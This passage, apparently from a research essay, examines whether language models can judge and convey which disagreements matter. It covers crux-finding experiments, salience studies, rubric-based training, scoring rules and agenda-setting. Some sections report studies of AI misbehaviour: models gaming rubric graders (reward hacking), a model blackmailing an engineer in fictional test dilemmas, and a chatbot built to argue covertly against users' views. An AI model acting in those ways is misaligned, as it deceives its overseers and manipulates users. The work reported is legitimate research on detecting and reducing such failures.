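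For each game or event, the researchers took 25 predicted cruxes and 25 discovered ones, grouped those that meant the same thing, and counted how many groups contained both kinds. They then shuffled the labels "predicted" and "discovered" among the 50 cruxes and counted again. In basketball, 13.4 per cent of the groups contained both kinds, compared with 39.2 per cent after shuffling. On Metaculus, the figures were 39.9 and 70.9 per cent.

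The models predicted one set of questions, and the forecasts then differed over a largely different set. The comparison doesn't measure whether the models did worse than guessing. Shuffling shows how much two lists would overlap if they came from the same source, whereas a list of random questions about cookery would hardly overlap with the discovered cruxes at all.

Before a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, for instance, the model predicted that a crux would be whether free throws decided the game. One point on which its forecasts disagreed was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. The predicted cruxes were often vaguer than the discovered ones, but that explains only part of the mismatch. When the researchers asked for more specific cruxes, the model supplied them, but the overlap stayed at about 17 per cent. Some discovered cruxes may also reflect the experiment's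 design. Each forecast used only one of three reports on each team, so two forecasts could differ merely because one report left out a fact.

The mismatch appeared in every model the researchers tested. The table gives the basketball results. The lists varied in length and some models repeated themselves more than others, so each overlap is comparable only with the shuffled figure beside it.

| Model | Cruxes per list (at most) | Overlap | After shuffling | Games below shuffled figure |
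|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25 | 13.4% | 39.2% | 55 of 59 |
| Qwen3 32B | 25 | 38.3% | 52.3% | 39 of 59 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 12 | 11.5% | 18.6% | 48 of 59 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12 | 14.4% | 30.3% | 55 of 59 |

The researchers had models predict the cruxes of their own and each other's forecasts. Models did only about one percentage point better on their own forecasts, which suggests they had very little special information about themselves.

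Cruxes extracted from a single finished forecast came much closer to the standard. In basketball the overlap was 18.8 per cent, compared with 25.1 per cent after shuffling, and on Metaculus there was no shortfall. But the cruxes from one basketball forecast covered less than a third of those found by comparing many forecasts.

Reber and colleagues acknowledge several limits to these results. They count every crux equally, so missing one that would barely move the forecast counts the same as missing one that would reverse it. Drawing a second set of predicted cruxes changed the Metaculus gap by about ten points. An AI system decided which cruxes matched, and the researchers chose its instructions by checking them against another AI system, not against people. They haven't tested whether the discovered cruxes help anyone make a better decision.

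Other experiments have found that models can report some of what drives their choices. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) describes training GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between options using randomly assigned weights for each attribute, such as a flat's size or noise level. In separate conversations, the models reported weights that correlated with those behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Models without the training could not guess the weights. But *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes that the training may also have taught the model a fact about its preferences, which it could recall without observing its own decision. And *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) cites several studies in which models' explanations systematically failed to describe the factors that decided their answers.

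When a chatbot says that the key question is whether the airline has enough cash, it may well be right about airlines, but this isn't a reliable report of what its forecast depended on. The forecast may not change if the user finds out that the airline has plenty of cash. She can check by telling the chatbot to assume so and seeing whether the forecast changes. She can also ask for the forecast in several new conversations and look for where the answers differ. In the basketball experiment, five of the nine forecasts were enough to find 61 per cent of the distinct cruxes.

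### Do models know what experts think is important?

The chatbot's remark could still be useful if it reflected what experts think. In the closest tests of this, models judge research questions and hypotheses, not disputes.

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) turned 120 recent articles from management journals into short pitches that gave the research question and the theory behind it, without methods, results or names. Judges had to place each article's journal in one of four prestige tiers, so random guesses would be right 25 per cent of the time. Eleven leading models averaged 31.1 per cent. A majority vote among the few journal editors and board members who rated each pitch was right 41.6 per cent of the time. A small model trained on thousands of earlier articles reached 59.2 per cent, so the pitches contained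 clues that the leading models did not use.

However, a journal's prestige is a rough proxy for a question's importance. A good journal may reject a paper on an important question because the study was weak, and the judges could not see the study. Individual experts also agreed with one another barely more than by chance.

In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate hypotheses that AI models had generated from puzzles in the scientists' own papers. More than 5,000 scientists gave usable ratings of how novel, feasible and probable each hypothesis was, and how willing they would be to pursue it. Three AI models then rated hypotheses on the same scales, and no model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any scale. The scientists rated weak ideas harshly, while the models rated nearly everything slightly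 above the middle. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores hardly helped.

None of those scales measures importance, and stronger models have since appeared. But if a model with the same tendency called nearly every dispute significant, readers couldn't use its grades to tell which disputes matter.

Models seem to do better at recognising which problems a field cares about. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with papers that human researchers later published. The proposals fell well short of the human papers overall, but matched them far more often on problems and motivations than on concrete approaches. The agents started from a research direction, which must have helped. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) cites human evaluations in which models often struggled to tell promising directions from ideas that were novel but trivial.

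These are hard tests, and they may make models look worse at judging disagreements than they are. Predicting where a new paper will appear is much harder than knowing that climate sensitivity affects more of climate science than the dispute over Arctic winters does. A leading model would very likely get the climate comparison right, because it could learn the answer from any good textbook. The studies don't establish how well models would do on disputes that textbooks don't cover.

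### What do models emphasise?

A model may judge importance well when asked but still emphasise the wrong things in its answers. Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, had 13 models summarise medical abstracts, meeting transcripts and sections of scientific papers in 200, 100, 50, 20 and 10 words. Information that remained in the shortest summaries counted as the most salient. The models also rated the importance of the same kinds of information directly, from 1 to 5.

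The priorities in a model's summaries hardly changed from one run to the next, with an average correlation of 0.98. But their correlation with the model's own ratings was only 0.33 on average, and 0.56 at best. For example, doctors gave the statistical results of clinical trials the top score of 5. The model rated them 4, but in its summaries it prioritized them at the equivalent of only 2.5.

Neither the models' ratings nor their summaries closely matched the ratings of 18 experts. The average correlation across models was 0.32 for the ratings and 0.24 for the summaries. This was partly because the experts disagreed with each other. The correlation between one expert's ratings and another's was 0.60 for meetings but only 0.16 for astrophysics, so in some fields the experts had little shared opinion for a model to match. The models all date from 2024 or earlier.

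Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, applied a similar method to contested questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment. They had eight models answer 28 questions at various lengths, and checked the answers against a list of 243 arguments for and against. Only 13 to 22 per cent of the arguments appeared consistently in a model's answers at every length from 50 to 200 words. The models prioritised socially libertarian arguments over authoritarian ones, and economically left-wing arguments over right-wing ones. On social questions, 62.5 per cent of answers opened with a libertarian argument.

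The study has no independent measure of which arguments matter most, so this doesn't show that the emphasis was wrong. But a user who assumes the first or longest argument is the most important will also pick up the political tilt.

More capable models won't necessarily close the gap between what they judge and what they emphasize. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, tested models on 40 research questions that nobody had answered. When asked directly, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98 per cent of them to be unstudied, but said so plainly in only 8 per cent of its ordinary answers. Across 22 models, the more capable ones tended to judge better but also to have larger gaps between what they judged and what they told the user.

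Whether a question is new is different from whether it is important, but models could fail in the same way on both. A model might correctly judge the Arctic dispute to be peripheral when asked, and still describe it to a user as though all of climate science were in doubt. Zyskind largely fixed the problem for novelty by getting the model's judgment first, building the answer from it, and separately checking the papers it cited. In 95 per cent of cases, GPT-6 Astra then reported that a question was open. A developer could try the same with importance, by having the model judge how much a dispute matters before it writes the answer.

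## How could judgments of importance be trained and scored?

A developer who wants a model to judge how much a dispute matters needs examples of good judgments, some for training and others for testing. Researchers already have ways to collect judgments, reward a model for matching them and measure how far off it is, but they developed these methods for other purposes, such as improving medical answers. Using them for judgments of importance is a proposal.

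### Where could the labels come from?

The most direct method is to ask experts to grade each dispute as peripheral, significant or core, much as guideline panels rate outcomes and radiologists rate discrepancies. But two experts who agree about a dispute may use the words differently, and specialists may think that everything in their own specialty is core. It would help to ask something more concrete. Experts could be given twenty claims in their field and asked to mark the ones that would have to change if a particular side were right. The grade could then depend on the number of marks. Any cut-off and choice of claims would be somewhat arbitrary, but critics could see both.

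Experts could instead look at two disputes at a time and say which matters more, so that they need not agree about what "core" means. The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank players from the results of their games, turns such choices into scores. If two disputes have scores s<sub>i</sub> and s<sub>j</sub>, the probability that an expert picks the first is

P(i over j) = e<sup>s<sub>i</sub></sup> / (e<sup>s<sub>i</sub></sup> + e<sup>s<sub>j</sub></sup>).

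A computer then finds the scores that make the experts' choices most probable. Suppose three-quarters of experts pick dispute A over dispute B. The odds are 3 to 1, so A's score is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. If three-quarters also pick B over C, A's lead over C should be about 2.2, and 90 per cent should pick A over C. If only 60 per cent do, a single score per dispute can't describe the experts' judgments, perhaps because they think about theory in one comparison and policy in another.

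The scores are only relative. Adding 10 to all of them would not change how they compare, so somebody still has to decide how high a score counts as "core". An even split could mean that every expert finds the choice difficult or that two camps have firm and opposite views. Few people know enough about both climate science and contract law to compare a dispute in one with a dispute in the other.

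Judgments of importance could be trained and scored on readers' votes, which are easy to collect in large numbers. On the debating website Kialo, users build a tree of claims under a thesis, each supporting or opposing the claim above it, and vote on how much impact each claim has. Durmus, Ladhak and Cardie (2020), in *The Role of Pragmatic and Discourse Context in Determining Argument Impact*, collected 47,219 claims on 741 topics, with 241,884 votes on a five-step scale. Under the thesis that torture is an acceptable way to interrogate prisoners, most voters gave the highest grade to the objection that it is wrong to harm a defenceless person. A claim supporting that objection, about state officials harming people without due process, was mostly rated as having low impact or none.

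Kialo's voters can see the whole line of argument, and they sometimes grade the same claim differently in different places. This is useful because a dispute can be central to one question and irrelevant to another.

But the votes are noisy. About 15,000 claims had at least five votes. Durmus and colleagues merged the five steps into three and kept only the 7,386 on which more than 60 per cent of voters agreed. Even on these clearer cases, their best model scored only 56 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed labels and wrong ones, compared with 25 for always guessing the most common label.

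Later models did better. *Exploring Discourse Structures for Argument Impact Classification* (2021) describes one that took account of how each claim relates to those before it and scored 58. In *Persona Knowledge-Aligned Prompt Tuning Method for Online Debate* (2024), Chan, Cheng and colleagues gave a newer model descriptions of imaginary audience members and their opinions. The model scored 68 with the descriptions and 64 without them.

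Filtering out half the claims makes the labels cleaner, but it removes the cases in which readers disagree about importance, which a model also needs to recognise. Voters may also reward a claim because it is true, well written or on their side. *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used Kialo's labels to train scoring models for an AI debater. The models were right 67 per cent of the time about support and 72 per cent about rebuttals. The debater marks an argument down if the opponent has a strong reply. This makes sense for winning a debate, but a claim with strong arguments on both sides may be the crux that a reader most needs to know about.

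Later events could supply labels that depend less on anyone's opinion. CruxBench, for example, scores a sub-question by how far its answer moves a betting market. Researchers could also measure how much people change their minds about a larger question once a dispute ends, or count citations to the work that ended it. Collecting such labels can take years, and scientists cite papers for many reasons, including to criticize them.

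Outcomes also show only the effects of the answer that turned out to be right. In 2011 physicists in Italy reported that neutrinos seemed to have travelled faster than light. The main cause was a loose cable, and physics did not change. Scored by what physicists later revised, the dispute would count as peripheral, even though the other answer would have overturned much of modern physics. Experts can consider what each answer would change, so their judgments are probably the best main source of labels. They could compare disputes in pairs to rank them within a field, and later outcomes could help check their judgments.

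### Rewarding the right emphasis

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. A program can grade a mathematical answer by comparing it with the known result. For open-ended questions, developers often use a *rubric*, a list of criteria that another model uses to grade the answer. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), rubrics are also useful when there is a known result, because they can penalise bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

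Rubrics can give more weight to criteria that matter more. HealthBench, an OpenAI test of answers in 5,000 health conversations, uses criteria written by doctors. An answer can gain up to 10 points for meeting a criterion that describes something good, and lose up to 10 for meeting one that describes something bad. A dangerous omission can therefore lower its score much more than clumsy wording.

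Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small model this way on medical and scientific questions. They had a larger model write between 7 and 20 criteria for each question and label each one. In one version of the method, an "essential" criterion had a weight of 1.0, an "important" one 0.7 and an "optional" one 0.3, while avoiding a "pitfall" was worth 0.9. The reward is

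r = Σ w<sub>j</sub>c<sub>j</sub> / Σ w<sub>j</sub>,

where w<sub>j</sub> is the weight of a criterion and c<sub>j</sub> is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not.

A rubric for the question "Do scientists disagree about climate change?" might have five criteria:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Says that people are the main cause of recent warming | 1.0 |
| Explains that climate sensitivity affects most projections of future warming | 0.7 |
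| Explains that the Arctic dispute concerns winters in certain regions | 0.7 |
| Describes how a warming Arctic might disturb the jet stream | 0.3 |
| Avoids implying that either dispute casts doubt on the cause of warming | 0.9 |

The weights add up to 3.6. An answer that does everything except explain what depends on the two disputes gets a reward of 2.2 / 3.6, or 0.61. Adding two good sentences of explanation would raise the reward to 1.

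The rubric's weights show how much each criterion matters to the answer, so even a criterion about a peripheral dispute can have a high weight. If the answer includes an importance grade, a program could compare it with the experts' grade. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a system that uses exact checks like this where possible and has a model judge the other criteria.

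In Gunjal and colleagues' best rubric method, the grader saw the whole rubric and gave one overall score. Models trained this way scored up to 31 per cent higher on HealthBench than models trained with a simple rating from 1 to 10. Fixed weights for each criterion gave more control but could be brittle. In a smaller comparison, models trained on AI-written rubrics scored 35.9 per cent if the rubric writer had seen a good reference answer and 32.0 per cent if it had not, while models trained on human-written rubrics scored 34.8 per cent. So experts might only need to explain well what depends on each dispute, and a model could turn their explanations into criteria.

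However, a model can learn to get higher scores from a grader without giving better answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with a weak or a strong grader and had three leading models check the criteria that the grader had just started to credit. With the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, the share of these credits that all three checkers rejected rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to train and to evaluate their models, so some of their improvement may not have been real.

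The graders often gave credit to answers that met only part of a criterion or merely mentioned the right topic. For example, if the criterion is "says that climate sensitivity affects the carbon budget but not the cause of warming", a careless grader might accept any answer that mentions the carbon budget. Splitting the criterion in two would help.

Better graders solved only part of the problem. Judges who used the rubric preferred the model trained with the strong grader, but judges who assessed the answers without the rubric preferred the original model. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

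If a rubric awards a point for each dispute an answer mentions, a model will learn to mention them all, and readers will have to guess which ones matter. Some criteria should therefore penalise answers for saying too much, such as by devoting more words to Arctic winters than to the cause of global warming.

### Teaching the reasons

Developers also train models on written principles, hoping the models will apply them to cases nobody anticipated. A principle for judging importance might be "Before you describe a disagreement, work out what would change if each side were right. If this is relevant to the user's question, tell them."

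No experiment described here trained a model on that principle, but Anthropic has compared ways of teaching a model to behave ethically. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested a model in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by doing something wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer. Training the model on about 10,000 similar cases in which the assistant behaved well reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the training answers also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

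Even so, training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, so the improved score was misleading. Kutasov and colleagues got better results by training on conversations in which the model advised users facing dilemmas. Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice reduced misbehaviour to about 1 per cent, about the same as 85 million tokens of cases like the test. The model trained on advice also did better in the audit. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

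A model trained on a list of graded disputes could similarly learn to associate "peripheral" with "Arctic winters" without learning how to judge a dispute it hasn't seen. A more promising training set would include explanations of what follows from each answer, in many fields, and conversations with users who have different decisions to make. The quality of the explanations would matter a lot. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit the constitution better, misbehaviour rose from about 1 to 19 per cent.

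Other evidence on whether such training carries over to new situations is mixed. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models could learn different values from identical training examples if they had first been trained on documents about different principles. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success with a related method. Training a model on documents about badly behaved AIs affected its behaviour in similar settings, but the effects tended to disappear after later reasoning training. In more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents described good or bad behaviour. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

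In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used and in audits of longer conversations. But each of these faults already had public tests that the agents could use to measure improvement. Anyone who wants to train models to judge importance would first need a test of that judgment.

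### How wrong is a wrong grade?

A good score should penalize a model less for calling a core dispute "significant" than for calling it "peripheral". It should also reward the model for reporting its actual uncertainty. The *ranked probability score*, which forecasters use for ordered categories, does both.

The model gives a probability to each grade. Let F<sub>1</sub> be its probability for peripheral, and F<sub>2</sub> its probability for peripheral or significant. O<sub>1</sub> is 1 if the right grade is peripheral and 0 otherwise, and O<sub>2</sub> is 1 if the right grade is peripheral or significant and 0 otherwise. The score is

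RPS = (F<sub>1</sub> − O<sub>1</sub>)² + (F<sub>2</sub> − O<sub>2</sub>)².

Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Suppose the right grade is core, so both O's are zero. A model that gives a probability of 0.1 to peripheral, 0.2 to significant and 0.7 to core has F<sub>1</sub> = 0.1 and F<sub>2</sub> = 0.3. It scores 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10. The table compares this forecast with two worse ones, and this score with ordinary squared error, which ignores the order of the grades.

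| Peripheral | Significant | Core | Ranked probability score | Ordinary squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.85 | 1.34 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.30 | 1.34 |

The last two forecasts give the right answer the same low probability, so their ordinary squared errors are equal. The ranked probability score is lower for the second because most of its probability is only one grade away from the right answer. A model also gets its best expected score by reporting its actual probabilities rather than exaggerating them.

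The score is only as good as the experts' grades, so researchers should first check how well the experts agree. *Weighted kappa* compares their disagreement with the amount that chance would produce, and counts large disagreements more heavily. A common version squares the distance between grades, so that being one grade apart counts as 1 and being two apart counts as 4. Then

κ<sub>w</sub> = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

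Suppose two experts grade 60 disputes on a three-grade scale, and each uses every grade 20 times. They agree on 38 disputes, are one grade apart on 20 and two apart on 2. If a one-grade gap counts as 1 and a two-grade gap as 4, their disagreement totals 20 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 28. The total expected by chance is 80, so weighted kappa is 1 − 28/80 = 0.65. A second pair, who use the grades equally often too, also agree on 38 disputes but are one grade apart on 10 and two apart on 12. Their disagreement totals 58, so their weighted kappa is 0.28. Ordinary kappa is 0.45 for both pairs because it counts all disagreements equally.

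Kappa can be low even when experts agree about most disputes, if nearly all the disputes get the same grade, because chance agreement is then high. Researchers should therefore report the full table of grades along with kappa.

### When the experts split

Experts may give different grades because the instructions were bad, or because they really disagree about how much a dispute matters, as Gould and Dawkins did about punctuated equilibrium. In the second case, forcing them to settle on one grade would hide a disagreement that readers should know about.

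The ranked probability score can account for disagreement among experts if each O is the share of experts who chose that grade or a lower one. Suppose that of ten experts, one says peripheral, four say significant and five say core. Then O<sub>1</sub> = 0.1 and O<sub>2</sub> = 0.5. The forecast of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 scores (0.1 − 0.1)² + (0.3 − 0.5)² = 0.04. A model that predicted the split exactly would score zero.

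Researchers could also score the forecast against each expert's grade and average the results. The forecast would then score 0.38, and even a perfect prediction of the split would score 0.34. The extra 0.34 comes entirely from the experts' disagreement with one another, so both methods rank models in the same order.

Averaging the grades themselves would be a mistake. If five experts say "peripheral" and five say "core", the average is "significant", which none of them believes. A model that confidently chose "significant" would score 0.5, which is worse than the 0.06 for a model that gave each grade a probability of one-third. A model that recognises such a split should tell the user about it and explain why some experts think so much depends on the answer.

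### A small test set

A first test could use 72 disputes, twelve from each of six fields: climate science, evolutionary biology, medicine, economics, law and ethics. Within each field, four disputes would be expected at each grade of importance. At every grade, half the questions should be nearly settled and half wide open, because otherwise a model could score well just by treating doubt as a sign of importance.

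Ten experts would rate the disputes in each field. Five should work on closely related questions and five elsewhere in the field, to show whether specialists overrate their own subjects. Each expert would say which answer they accept, rate the certainty of the evidence on a four-level scale, as GRADE panels do, and mark which of the field's other claims would have to change if each answer were right. In ethics, they could rate the strength of the arguments instead. They would also assign a probability to each importance grade. At ten minutes per dispute, the 720 sets of ratings would take 120 hours.

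The model would get separate scores for support, certainty and importance, because in a combined score, accurate estimates of expert opinion could mask poor judgments of importance. The support score could be the average gap between the percentages the model reports and the experts' actual answers. The other two could use the ranked probability score.

These grades measure structural importance. A question that tests practical importance would have to specify a person and a decision, such as whether a power grid operator in Ontario should buy more reserve capacity. The raters should include people who make such decisions.

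A model can judge a dispute's importance correctly when asked and still give the wrong impression in an ordinary answer, so the test should cover both. Readers who haven't seen the experts' grades could read the model's answer to a typical user's question and then grade the dispute. If the model gives the Arctic dispute a low grade but its readers call it core, training should focus more on the model's answers than on its judgment.

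Several checks would catch models that score well for bad reasons:

- *Always choosing the middle.* When the experts' grades are evenly divided, a model that always says "significant" with complete confidence scores 0.67 on average. One that gives each grade a probability of one-third scores 0.44, so any useful model has to beat that. The researchers should also report how often each model chooses each grade.
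- *Political asymmetry.* The test could add twelve pairs of political disputes that experts from left and right consider about equally important. One pair might ask how many jobs a higher minimum wage costs, which its opponents emphasise, and how much it reduces poverty, which its supporters emphasise. If a model rates the left's favoured disputes 0.3 grades too high and the right's 0.1 too low, it has a tilt of 0.4 grades. If the tilt typically varies by 0.6 grades from pair to pair, twelve pairs could reliably detect only an average tilt of about half a grade.
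- *Flattery.* The model should grade each dispute for a neutral user, for one who favours one side and for one who favours the other. Suppose it gives the neutral user probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and a sceptic 0.05, 0.55 and 0.4. The most likely grade is the same, but numbering the grades from 1 to 3 shows that the average has risen from 2.0 to 2.35. A coarse scale would miss this shift. Researchers should compare it with the shift that harmless rewording causes, and should change only the user's opinions, since a user's circumstances can properly affect practical importance.

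When a model grades the written explanations, the ranking of the models being tested can depend on the grader. Researchers should therefore use graders from several companies and compare a sample of the grades with human judgments.

To find out whether training has taught a general skill, developers should keep two of the six fields out of the training data. They could also test the model on a few disputes from an invented science, which no model could have read about in a textbook. A page would list the science's claims and show which depend on which, so the right answer would be known exactly. Failing this test would be a bad sign, but passing it would not guarantee success on real sciences, where researchers seldom write down such dependencies.

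The best benchmark for the model is another expert. For each of the ten experts, researchers could score that expert's probabilities and the model's against the grades of the other nine. The model's grades would be worth showing to users in a trial if it did about as well as a typical expert in fields it wasn't trained on. If it did no better than giving each of the three grades a probability of one-third, the developer should leave the grades out.

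## Should an AI system rank disagreements at all?

It might be better for a model not to say how much a disagreement matters, even if it could judge this as well as a typical expert. A ranking could influence too many people, present someone's values as facts, or prolong a field's mistakes. These are serious objections, but there is also a serious case for ranking.

### Every answer already ranks

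A model that answers a question about climate change in 400 words has to decide which disputes to mention, which to put first and how much space to give each. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw, who studied news coverage of the 1968 US presidential campaign, concluded that people learn how important an issue is from the length and position of a story. A model that declines to rank disputes explicitly therefore still ranks them through selection, order and length, without telling the user that it has done so or why.

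AI models leave out many arguments when they answer contested questions. When Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan allowed eight models up to 1,000 words on such a question, none put forward more than 58.4 per cent of the listed arguments on average. The models also framed arguments differently. When an answer opened with a socially authoritarian argument, the model raised it only to dismiss it 9.6 per cent of the time, compared with 2.0 per cent for libertarian openings. Users would struggle to object to this emphasis because it is unstated, but they could object to a sentence saying that one dispute matters more than another.

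Readers also have limited time. Suppose a subject has twelve live disputes, two of which could change a reader's conclusion, and she has time to look into two. If the list of disputes is accurate but unranked, she can do no better than pick at random, which gives her a 1 in 66 chance of finding both important ones and about a two-thirds chance of missing both.

Anthropic's constitution already counts selective emphasis as a way of misleading people, but getting the emphasis right may not be enough if a model never says how much a disagreement matters. As with the sections of a Wikipedia article, readers can't tell from length alone whether a dispute is important or merely complicated.

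### Telling people what to think about

McCombs and Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what concerned them most, regardless of what politicians were saying. The voters' priorities closely matched those of the news media. Researchers use the term *agenda-setting* for the media's influence on what people think about, as distinct from what they think. Most later comparisons between the priorities of the media and the public have found correlations of 0.5 or more. These correlations don't prove that coverage causes the public's concerns, since editors also cover what already worries their readers. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) describes how researchers extended the idea from whole issues to the aspects of an issue that coverage makes prominent, which is closer to ranking the disputes within a subject.

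The power to rank disagreements is more worrying in a chatbot than in a newspaper editor. Newspapers disagree about what belongs on the front page, and anyone can compare them, whereas a popular model can give the same ranking to a vast number of people in private conversations. Those people may also put up little resistance. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better, with a language model that some of them thought was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade it.

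Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that models were more persuasive in open argument than world-championship debaters and professional canvassers, mainly because they supplied more information more quickly. But Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no sign of comparable effects outside such studies.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, it began to argue covertly against some participants' views on a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, by adding a sentence or two when a conversation touched on a topic like jobs or taxes. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them finished with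 one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income.

Eight weeks of covert argument changed support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect on a broader index of attitudes was 0.034 standard deviations, just large enough to detect. The single open conversation changed support for the payment by 21 points.

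This is good evidence that a company can't easily change people's politics by slipping arguments into conversations about other things. The chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and it never did so with 40 per cent of the people it was supposed to persuade. When it did raise the subject, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

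The study by Velez and colleagues is much weaker evidence about emphasis. A model that ranks disputes already has an opportunity to influence the user, because the user has asked about the subject and the model has to put something first. The researchers also measured what people thought of a policy, but not how important they considered it or which disputes about it they would look into. A chatbot could convince someone that basic income was the issue on which to decide her vote without changing her opinion of it.

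In a more relevant side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a favourable account and others a balanced one. The favourable account moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the covert arguments, and much of the difference remained three weeks later. Selective emphasis evidently has more effect when people are already discussing the subject. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that interacting with language models temporarily moved people's value priorities towards personal concerns, even when the model had no assigned persuasive direction.

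So the power is probably real, but a developer can't give it up by telling a model not to rank. It is more useful to ask which form of that power outsiders can check. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot says, so independent auditors can look for it there. A stated ranking would be even easier to check, because auditors could compare it directly with the judgments of experts or of people from different parties.

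The model should also give its reasons. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which offers people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgment by deceiving them. Stray similarly argues that a chatbot may legitimately change someone's mind with a good argument, but not by leaving out key information or perspectives. If Tomaino is right, however, many users won't argue, so giving reasons reduces the danger of a bad ranking but doesn't eliminate it.

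### Whose values?

The philosopher Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, discusses experiments on whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer in laboratory animals. Researchers compare cancer rates in dosed and undosed animals, and have to decide how large a difference to count as a real effect. A stricter standard makes them less likely to report a danger that doesn't exist but more likely to miss a real one. They can't reduce both risks without a better experiment, so choosing a standard means deciding which mistake would be worse. Douglas concludes that scientists need moral and social values to make that choice well.

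Douglas's argument is about whether to accept a scientific claim, but it applies even more strongly to judgments of importance. Two people can agree on every probability in the dioxin debate and still disagree about how much it matters, because one is thinking of cancer patients and the other of the cost of closing factories. This point isn't especially controversial. Douglas recounts in *Values in Science* that philosophers who wanted to keep values out of scientific inference never denied that values help determine what scientists choose to study.

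A model could leave value judgments to the user. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued similarly in 1956 that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and need not accept or reject it. A model could say, "If low doses cause cancer, the present limit prevents fewer deaths than regulators assumed," and let the user decide how to weigh those deaths against the cost of a stricter limit.

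This helps, but it doesn't remove the model's influence. Douglas observes that scientists make many choices before the public sees anything, such as how to classify an ambiguous result, and that people treat what scientists tell them as authoritative. A model similarly chooses which consequences to mention. If it describes the deaths but not the factories, it has already done much of the weighing for the reader.

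Declining to rank disagreements doesn't make an AI system neutral. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, give the example of a user who asks what share of a budget should go to schools. A model that replies only with the current share takes no position, but readers may think it endorses that figure. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites the philosopher John Rawls, who thought it impossible for a society's institutions to be neutral in their effects, whatever their aims. Douglas's argument is a good reason not to present a ranking as a plain fact, but it doesn't justify leaving the ranking out, because the same values would still shape the answer and be harder to see.

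### Forty-three arcseconds

A ranking based on expert opinion inherits the experts' mistakes. Nineteenth-century astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit slowly turns, moving its closest point to the Sun by about 575 arcseconds per century. The pull of the other planets accounts for about 532 of these. The remaining 43 are roughly the width of a coin seen from a hundred metres away.

Urbain Le Verrier, who drew attention to the discrepancy in 1859, had already predicted the existence of Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. He sensibly suggested that unseen matter near the Sun, perhaps another planet, was pulling on Mercury. Astronomers searched for the planet for decades and never found it. In November 1915, Einstein showed that his new theory of gravitation, general relativity, makes an orbit turn by an extra angle of

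Δφ = 6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

each time the planet goes round. Here G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is the planet's average distance from the Sun (strictly, half the length of its orbit), and e measures how elongated the orbit is. For Mercury, this comes to 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, and 415 × 0.1035 is 43. The discrepancy became some of the first strong evidence that Newton's theory was wrong.

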